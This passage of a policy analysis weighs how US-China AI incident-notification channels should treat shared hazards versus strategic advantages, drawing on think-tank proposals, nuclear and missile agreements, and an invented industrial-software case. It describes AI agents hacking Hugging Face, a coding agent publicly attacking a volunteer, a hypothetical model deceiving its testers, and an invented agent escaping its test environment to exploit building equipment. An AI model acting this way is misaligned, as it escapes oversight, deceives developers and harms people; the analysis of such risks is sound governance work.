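In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The wording would presumably cover this as a serious incident involving an American company's models. A notice about it would be a mixed warning, since Beijing would learn both that OpenAI had failed to contain its agents and that the agents were good at breaking into an AI company. The wording would probably not cover the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found the same year, because the models had only produced mathematics and nobody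 had been attacked.

### Proposals for a channel about shared risks

Before the September agreement, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had outlined a similar channel in more detail in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Elmgren was one of the three American specialists who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026.

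They argue first that the existing lines between Washington and Beijing are weak. The telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. The lines also lack people who could explain what a malfunctioning AI system was doing.

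Elmgren and Koh limit the new channel to shared risks. They list misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. The channel would be voluntary and give neither side an "asymmetric advantage". Attacks that one side blames on the other would be handled elsewhere. Of the proposals, this one comes closest to a rule that covers only hazard-revealing warnings.

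But their definition of an incident works against that aim, because it requires an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The hypothetical case of the model that deceived its testers would not qualify, since nobody was in danger and there was no emergency. Yet the notice about that model describes a danger both countries share. Elmgren and Koh also want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel working, so a notice about deception might go through those instead.

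Notices about two of the listed risks can also alert rivals to a strategic advantage. If a criminal group used a model to shut down a port, the notice would reveal what the model could do. If a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, were stolen, other developers could respond to the notice by improving their security, but a rival's spies could also learn from it that a stolen copy exists and is perhaps easier to get than the original.

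Elmgren and Koh propose that the State Department run the channel in the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In China, the foreign ministry could run it with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to break down during a political dispute. Using civilian agencies would also send loss-of-control notices to officials who deal with AI developers.

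They think the idea is politically feasible if both governments see roughly equal risks. They cite Xi's remarks on "technological loss of control" and a 2025 Chinese emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They also cite Claude Mythos Preview, which seems to have changed the Trump administration's approach to AI risk and worried Chinese specialists. Mythos was mainly news of a strategic advantage, so if they are right about its effect, that kind of news helped create interest in a channel for warnings about shared dangers.

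*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, the later IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body instead of just a line for alerts. The body would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for incident notification and review incidents afterwards. This design leaves more room for capability notices than the first one, because routine exchanges about "AI risks" could in principle include what models can do.

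Godek and Elmgren base the structure on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. However, China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

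Secrecy also limits the comparison. Officers can discuss a near-collision without describing either ship's weapons, and each side could already see the other's ship. An AI developer would often find it much harder to explain a near miss without revealing what the model did and how well it did it.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

A government also needs a way to decide which events are worth reporting abroad. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* and tested them on ten incidents, most of them real and well documented.

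An assessor applies the criteria in order, asking first whether AI helped cause the incident, and then whether existing law excludes that kind of case, as it often does for military systems. In the third step, the assessor refers an incident directly for international coordination, even if nobody has been harmed, if it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of control by the developer. The assessor then checks whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it can be reversed. The last step covers near misses that reveal a weakness other systems may share.

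Each incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should hear about it or may need help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Five of the ten incidents were classed as escalate, two as alert and three as discard.

Three of the five escalated cases involved foreign states or groups linked to them. In one, a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against several countries. The other two were Russian influence operations, one of which planted propaganda in material that AI models learn from. A notice to Beijing or Moscow about any of these would be an accusation. Elmgren and Koh would keep such cases out of their channel, so a U.S.-China channel that combined the two schemes would exclude the Claude Code case.

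In the incident closest to a pure hazard, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Gomez and colleagues classify this as loss of control, but it reached only the alert group, which seems reasonable for one unpleasant episode. The hypothetical model that deceived its testers would probably reach the alert group too, as a near miss. The hypothetical model that could break into networks would never enter the process, because its notice describes no incident.

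The second gate excluded the reported use of AI by Israel's armed forces to choose targets. Gomez and colleagues don't propose a military exclusion, but they defer to existing ones. This removes much of the news about military advantage before anyone considers how serious it is.

The tests also exposed problems with existing laws. Most of the reporting triggers in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, require harm to have happened already. Under the Californian law, the theft of a model's weights doesn't have to be reported until it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then, a warning is too late to help another country much. Gomez and colleagues prefer the World Health Organization's approach, which requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

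They found only one trigger in these laws that doesn't require confirmed harm, the clause in SB 53 on models that use deception against their developer to subvert its controls. The one clear example of early reporting therefore concerns a hazard. But the clause excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so the hypothetical testers' company might not have to report deception they had set out to provoke. The clause also requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

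Ten incidents are too few to measure how often the criteria work, and other assessors might have sorted some of them differently. Two of the escalations look doubtful even by the paper's own account. Neither sexualised deepfakes from the Grok chatbot nor psychological harm to chatbot users reached the required level in any single category, and they counted as severe only after the researchers grouped many smaller harms together.

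The developer is usually the only one who sees a danger before it causes harm, and it has the least reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues therefore argue for mandatory reporting within each country. Without it, a government might comply fully with its agreement to notify a rival but send no warning because it doesn't know of the danger.

### Lists of dangerous events and abilities

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes that companies report six kinds of critical safety incident within about 72 hours: theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failure of biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. The article also supports testing models for dangerous capabilities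 before release, but predicts that some of the evaluations will stay classified.

The Beijing red lines instead set out what AI systems should never be able to do. Western and Chinese scientists drew them up in March 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of talks on extreme risks. Under these red lines, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. No system should seek undue power or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The fifth line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four.

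The scientists meant these as limits for governments to enforce, not as a notification rule. If two governments did use them as triggers for notification, they would have to tell each other about their models' capabilities. For example, they would have to report a test showing that a model could hack without human help, even if it had not yet attacked anyone.

The table compares the main items in the four schemes. The last column applies the one-question test of whether building the same thing would increase or reduce the danger a rival faces.

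| Crossing | Elmgren and Koh | Gomez and colleagues | GCSP | Beijing red lines | Kind of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, even before harm | Yes, if significant | Partly, as power seeking | Hazard |
| Deception of developers | Not named | Not a trigger by itself | Yes, if it defeats safety measures | Yes, if consistent and about the other lines | Hazard |
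| Biological weapons assistance | Only as misuse by non-state actors | Yes, even before harm | Yes, if safeguards fail | Yes | Mainly hazard |
| Theft of model weights | Yes, by third parties | Yes, even before harm | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Cyber offence | Accidents and misuse by non-state actors | Yes, in the espionage case | Yes, if autonomous and harmful | Yes, as an ability | Mixed after an incident, advantage after a test |
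| AI research automation | No | No | No | Yes, if it needs no human approval | Mixed |

AI research automation appears only in the Beijing list because the other schemes apply to incidents. A model that speeds up its developer's research injures nobody and sets off no alarm, so those schemes do not cover it.

### Nuclear and missile agreements

Governments have written notification rules for dangerous technologies before, including some that were purely military. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. It requires each side to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war. The same duty applies if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. Neither side has to say how powerful the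 weapon is or how it works, since those details wouldn't help the other government know that it isn't under attack.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which followed Chernobyl, requires far more detail. It applies when an accident releases or may release radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The country concerned must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. Neighbours need this information to protect people and crops.

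The convention handles military secrets mostly through its list of facilities, for which it sets strict and detailed reporting duties. The list covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on warships, as well as fuel plants and waste stores. It omits nuclear weapons, where disclosure could expose an arsenal. A separate article lets states report other nuclear accidents voluntarily, and all five recognised nuclear powers have declared that they would report accidents involving weapons.

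Unlike those two agreements, the 1988 agreement on missile launches covers weapons that work as intended. The United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including in routine tests. Each notice includes the planned date, launch area and impact area. For a submarine launch, the country only has to name a quarter of an ocean as the launch area, so it doesn't reveal where the submarine is.

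Advance notice of missile launches is probably the best precedent for reporting an advantage, and it works by revealing very little. The receiver learns when and roughly where to expect a missile, but nothing about its accuracy or payload. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to share technical data from missile tests, but as part of START, the 1991 treaty that also limited how many missiles each could have and let inspectors check.

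A missile launch is also hard to hide. Soviet satellites and radar could detect an American launch without Moscow being notified, so the agreement mainly gave Moscow earlier warning and reassurance. AI tests can't be detected this way, so even a notice with as little detail as a missile notice could have given Beijing its first news of the cryptographic discoveries.

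## Whether notification rules should treat the two kinds differently

Washington and Beijing could write a notification rule for AI capabilities in at least four ways. They could file the same report each time an AI system crosses a capability threshold, or report only hazards. They could report both hazards and advantages but handle them differently. Or they could tell the people who can defend against an advantage before telling any rival government.

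An invented case helps compare these designs. An American company is testing an unreleased model, which finds 40 serious and previously unknown flaws in industrial control software. This software runs the pumps, valves and turbines in water plants, power stations and factories. A European supplier makes it, and plants in the United States and China use it. The supplier needs four months to write repairs. Plants then need eight more to install them, because operators can seldom shut down a water system for an update. In one of 200 test runs, the model also leaves its test environment without being told to and tries to exploit one of the flaws in the cooling system of the company's building.

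A warning that covers both the 40 flaws and the escape is mixed, because the flaws are mostly news of an advantage and the escape is news of a danger that Chinese developers may share.

| Design | What the United States sends | Who receives it first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for every crossing | A standard form with the type of ability and its severity | One office in the Chinese government | Within 72 hours |
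| Hazards only | An account of the misbehaviour and what to check | China's AI regulator, for Chinese developers | Within 72 hours |
| Both, handled differently | The same hazard notice, plus advice on protecting plants | The AI regulator for the hazard, China's network defenders for the advice | The hazard within 72 hours, the advice within 30 days |
| Defenders first | The full list of flaws, then general advice to China | The supplier, or a third body that both states trust | The supplier at once, China when repairs are ready |

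These deadlines are invented too, though a 2022 American law does require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours.

### One form for everything

Under a single rule, Beijing would receive something like this:

> A model under test at an American company has crossed the agreed cyber threshold by finding 40 unknown flaws in industrial control software without human help.

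Chinese officials learn from the notice that the ability exists, who has it and roughly how strong it is, but not which product has the flaws. A water plant can do very little with that information. An intelligence service can do more, because it learns that this kind of search works on this kind of software. Naming the product would help the plant, but it would also help attackers until a patch exists.

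With a single rule, nobody has to sort discoveries in a hurry. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes one for reports within the United States. People who discover a dangerous ability would tell a central coordinator, which would pass the report to whichever agencies and companies could defend against it. The paper's definition of a dual-use capability covers help with weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking and evading human control, so reports of shared danger and of strategic advantage would go to the same office. It estimates that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

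Treating the two kinds alike makes sense for a government that receives reports from its own companies, since it wants to know about both. It makes less sense between rival states. The proposed form includes how much computing power the developer used, on which chips and at what location. An American official needs these details to judge a report, but a Chinese official could use them to estimate the cost of catching up, and a saboteur could use the location to find the site.

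### Hazards only

A hazards-only rule would leave out the 40 flaws:

> In one test, an AI agent left its test environment without being told to and tried to operate real equipment, so developers of similar agents should check how they isolate their tests.

Chinese developers can act on this information the same day, and it reveals fairly little about how well the model hacks. But the operators of Chinese water plants don't learn about the flaws, so the plants stay exposed to anyone else who finds them.

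*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, comes closest to this design. The think tank proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. It also wanted both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and control, meaning methods of getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them under human direction. It argued that American laboratories might publish some of this work even if Chinese ones didn't, because it would make Chinese models safer too. It wanted the United States to guard the rest of its AI technology closely.

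But the think tank, which proposed sharing only hazards, also suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. To be useful, the briefing would have had to explain how the agents got in, which would have made it a warning of both shared danger and strategic advantage.

### Separate notices for the hazard and the flaws

If the two governments handled hazards and advantages differently, Beijing would get the same hazard notice within 72 hours. A month later, the people who defend Chinese networks would get another:

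> Operators of this supplier's controllers should disconnect them from the internet and restrict remote access until repairs arrive in about three months.

Chinese plants can now protect themselves before a repair exists. But the notice names the supplier, so Chinese hackers know where to look. They may find some of the flaws before American plants have acted, so the timing matters a great deal.

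According to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders have time to respond if adversaries don't know that the ability is available, or if they know but have no access to a model that has it. A notice to China removes the first protection against China, so American plants then depend on China having no access to such a model.

Suppose China would build a comparable model in 12 months without a notice, but could hurry and build one within nine months of receiving it. If the notice goes out on the first day, China could have the model in month 9, three months before the plants finish their repairs. If it goes out in month 3 or later, hurrying would not give China the model before the repairs are finished in month 12. The 30-day deadline is therefore too early in this example. If the notice waited until month 4, when the repairs become available, Chinese plants would miss only the interim advice to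 disconnect.

### Defenders first

The last design starts with the supplier:

> The attached file describes 40 flaws in your controllers. We will keep the flaws confidential while you prepare repairs for all your customers, including those in China.

Chinese officials learn that the flaws existed and how to fix them in month 4, when plants in both countries can begin installing the repairs. The supplier may not mention that an AI model found the flaws, although 40 repairs at once would make people wonder whether one had.

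O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the American cyber-defence agency CISA. The developer then tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later an adversary builds a comparable model and attacks American infrastructure, with minimal effect. The scenario shows how a head start could give defenders time to repair flaws before an adversary can exploit them, but its ending is invented, so it isn't evidence that the scheme would work.

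They leave open how the United States should share such reports across borders. Their possible responses to a report include both warning affected governments and imposing export controls to keep foreign actors from getting the ability. A rival that received a warning and new export controls in the same month would probably pay more attention to the controls.

In Ding's example, a confidential channel to defenders greatly reduced pursuit after public warnings, as long as it didn't leak. A supplier with customers in both countries might leak easily. China has a rule on reporting flaws to the industry ministry, so sharing the file with a Chinese branch could mean sharing it with the state.

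A third body would be harder to arrange than a supplier. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at the British think tank Chatham House, suggests giving government AI safety institutes formal roles in a crisis as trusted technical authorities, but the international network of these institutes left China out. Wilkinson and colleagues also judge that China cannot accept verification that lets outsiders see confidential model weights and training processes. For software flaws, the supplier is a decent substitute because it wants to keep customers in both countries. But there is no supplier for a weakness in the mathematics of encryption or for automated AI research.

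### What protects a receiver and what helps it copy

All four designs would work better if a notice could help the receiver protect itself without helping it build the same model. For the industrial software, most of the information needed for protection can be separated fairly well from the information needed to build the model. It also has to be separated from details that would help someone attack.

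| Information | Does it help protect plants? | Does it help copy the model? | Does it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and safe settings | Yes | No | Somewhat, because attackers can study a repair |
| The name of the product | Yes | No | Yes, until plants install the repairs |
| Full details of the flaws | Mainly by letting the supplier write repairs | Very little | Yes |
| The fact that an AI model found them | A little, by adding urgency | Yes, by showing that the search works | A little |
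| The prompts and tools that drew out the ability | Yes, if the plant's defenders have a strong model | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods, data and model design | No | Yes | Only by helping it build a model |

O'Brien and colleagues would leave everything in the last row out of reports, even those to the American government, because it is commercially sensitive and thieves might want it. Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the proposals for U.S.-China talks, also objects to sharing either the prompts each side uses to make models disclose sensitive data or specialist knowledge from dual-use fields such as biology.

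Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look at joint safety research, which involves much more contact than a notice does. They judge how far four risks apply to each of four areas of research. The risks are that joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a shared system.

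Bucknall and colleagues find two areas easier to share. One is verification, or ways of checking a claim about an AI system. A check can be limited to what one side has already stated, much as the Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights over other countries but capped the cameras' resolution. The other is protocols, or agreed procedures, which mostly record what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues count standards for reporting AI incidents among these. Rivals can therefore agree on the form of a notice and who receives it without revealing much.

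Shared infrastructure and evaluations are harder. To measure a model's dangerous abilities, researchers have to draw them out, and the technique they use may also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A rival can also use a good test as a target when improving its own models. And to estimate what an AI attack would do to a country's infrastructure, researchers may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would give a rival. These are judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't measure the risks or compare the benefits of each area.

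By their analysis, hazard notices may be less harmless than they seem. A warning about deception is most useful with a test attached, but the test may contain a technique that a rival would want to copy. Sharing safety research can also help rivals build more capable models. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers made them safer, but it also improved their performance. The Center for American Progress argues that alignment and control techniques are not a long-term competitive advantage, but this is probably too strong as a general claim.

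In the early 1960s the United States set a good precedent for protecting a rival without arming it. It shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

Protective information may also reduce a receiver's reason to compete. The earlier receiver is 70% sure of the sender's progress and wants the ability partly for self-defence, so h is −2 and its return from speeding up in Ding's equation is +6. If it can get the repairs without building the model, it loses the defensive reason to build, so h goes back to 3 and the return falls to +1. If the repairs also leave fewer targets worth attacking and cut the value of catching up from 10 to 6, the return is 4.2 − 3 − 3 = −1.8, and the receiver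 keeps to its schedule. These numbers are invented, and a state that mainly wanted the model for attack would have different starting values.

A notice about software flaws can include nearly all the information needed for protection and very little that helps a rival copy the model. A notice about weak encryption can also include much of what is needed, since it can name the safe standards. A notice about deception can describe the behaviour and a general test, but has to leave out the sender's best techniques. For biological weapons, a notice could recommend stricter screening of DNA orders, but details of how to evade the screening would be dangerous. For automated AI research, a notice could include almost nothing protective and would mainly reveal that the sender is ahead.

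### The case for separate treatment

The main argument for handling hazards and advantages differently is that it would make receiving states less likely to pursue the capabilities they learn about. A hazard notice gives the receiver a reason to be careful, but its effect is weaker if it also describes a tool the receiver would like to have. In the industrial case, a single form covering both would have shown the 40 flaws to officials who might otherwise have read only about the escape.

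Separate notices also leave spies less to steal. A receiving office that held every capability report from both countries would be an excellent target. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies already hesitate to report to their own government because they fear leaks. Under the split design, the office would hold only hazard notices, which are meant for wide circulation, and repair advice, which plants will have to see anyway.

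Agreement may also be easier. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television called in a post for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress thought the two governments should begin by defining "genuine security threat" narrowly. This distinction is close to the one between hazards and advantages but doesn't quite match it. A model that could shut down water plants would be a security threat to China, and also a sign that China was losing a technological competition.

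Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said that China's ruling party did not want rogue AI agents breaking into its computers and water authorities any more than Americans did (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). A notice about the escape would fit this shared interest well. A notice about the 40 flaws would fit it only if both governments fear rogue agents and criminals more than they value being able to attack each other's plants.

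In their Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) sort information by content instead of by type of danger. Their list of topics includes cyber attack as well as weapons of mass destruction and failures of reliability. Technical experts from both governments would exchange methods of testing for these risks and reducing them, and might also promise to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent. Neither side would bargain or make concessions, and the talks would exclude export controls.

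Access to American models would also be restricted. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who called such access "politically radioactive". In the industrial case, Chinese experts might therefore learn how Americans test a model for this ability but could not run the model on their own plants.

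That seems backwards if Bucknall and colleagues are right about evaluations. A testing method, unlike a list of repairs, can help a rival improve its model. MacCarthy and Schonander could reply that general methods are already public and that better testing would make Chinese models safer. Many methods are public, but probably not the ones that would surprise a Chinese laboratory.

### Objections to separate treatment

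Critics can object that most crossings are mixed, so officials would spend the important first days arguing about categories. The best reply is that officials can classify each sentence of a notification instead of the whole crossing. In the industrial case, they would send the sentence about the escape to developers and the sentence about repairs to plants, without having to decide whether the model as a whole is a hazard or an advantage. This works less well if they can't explain the escape without describing a flaw, and it doesn't work for automated research, where the same fact is both the danger and the advantage.

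A sender will also choose the label that suits it. American officials could treat the escape as part of a cyber test and report everything under the slower rule. To limit this, the two governments could agree on a list of hazards in advance and require fast notice whenever one occurred, whatever else the model had done. The sender could also give the receiver a hash of its full hazard report on the first day, as Anthropic did with flaws it had not published, and reveal the report a year later. This would not help if the sender never wrote a report, but it is a small example of the verification that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe to share.

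The objection about coverage is harder to answer, because a rule limited to hazards leaves out the abilities that rivals fear most. When China's security minister wrote about foreign AI in September 2026, he named two American models that were good at hacking. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that each government needs to see enough of what the other fears, and of how it is managing the danger, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for "reckless acceleration". A channel that excluded cyber attacks would do little to reduce that suspicion.

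But a broader rule might not produce the missing notices, because governments are unlikely to report their best means of attack. If they promise to report them and then don't, a rival may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to report. A rule that openly excludes these abilities at least avoids that mistake. Advice about repairs would also address part of China's fear, since a repaired plant is safer from every attacker. It would not help against a flaw that American agencies had decided to keep secret for their own use.

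Disclosure may also be less dangerous than letting a rival discover the secret. Suppose the United States says nothing about the 40 flaws and a Chinese spy learns of them in month 3. Beijing might reasonably conclude that Washington was preparing to attack China's water supply. Secrecy can undermine restraint even before anyone discovers the secret, as Fudenberg and Koh found for models that stay hidden until deployment.

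A time limit on secrecy would address much of this. The supplier could have its four months, but China would then have to receive a notice even if the repairs weren't finished. The United States could add that it had told the supplier about every flaw the model found and kept none for itself. O'Brien and colleagues mention a similar measure, in which a government signals credibly that it won't turn a capability into a weapon. China could check that the repairs worked and would know when to expect a notice, though it couldn't confirm that the list of flaws was complete. The case for separate treatment is weakest for automated research, where there is no repair to wait for and a few months of secrecy could give the sender a very long lead.

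### The case for telling a rival nothing

Some people would reject all four designs because they oppose sharing anything with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues report that critics see cooperation on AI as an unacceptable risk to national security, and the four risks the paper identifies support much of the critics' argument. That argument is quite strong in the industrial example. China could use early news of the flaws to attack American plants, and the United States would have no assurance that China would report a similar discovery. American companies also work under more public scrutiny than Chinese ones, so even a rule that treated both countries equally might lead the United States to disclose more. And once a channel exists, officials may share information through it just to show that it works.

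Safety talks have sceptics in China too. According to Thorbecke, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Someone who believed this would treat a hazard notice as pressure to slow down, and might refuse to send one in return.

Supporters of talks answer that a government receives information through them as well as giving it. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials expected talks to give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable answer to an American critic, but it would give a Chinese official who read it one more reason to say little. The Carnegie Endowment argues that each country gains if the other gets better at building AI safely, an argument either government could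 accept. It recommends only "limited and strategic" sharing of information about emerging threats and ways to detect and reduce them.

A government can want to stay ahead and still share some information. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls on China but also supports talks on AI safety, as long as they stay narrow. He hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should attempt less than that.

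The critics' case is strongest for details of flaws that have no repair yet, and none of the four designs requires sending those to Beijing. Their case is much weaker once the supplier has written the repairs. To keep even the repairs from China, the United States would have to stop a European company from fixing its Chinese customers' controllers. Criminals, other states and any AI agent that escaped from a test could then still exploit the flaws.
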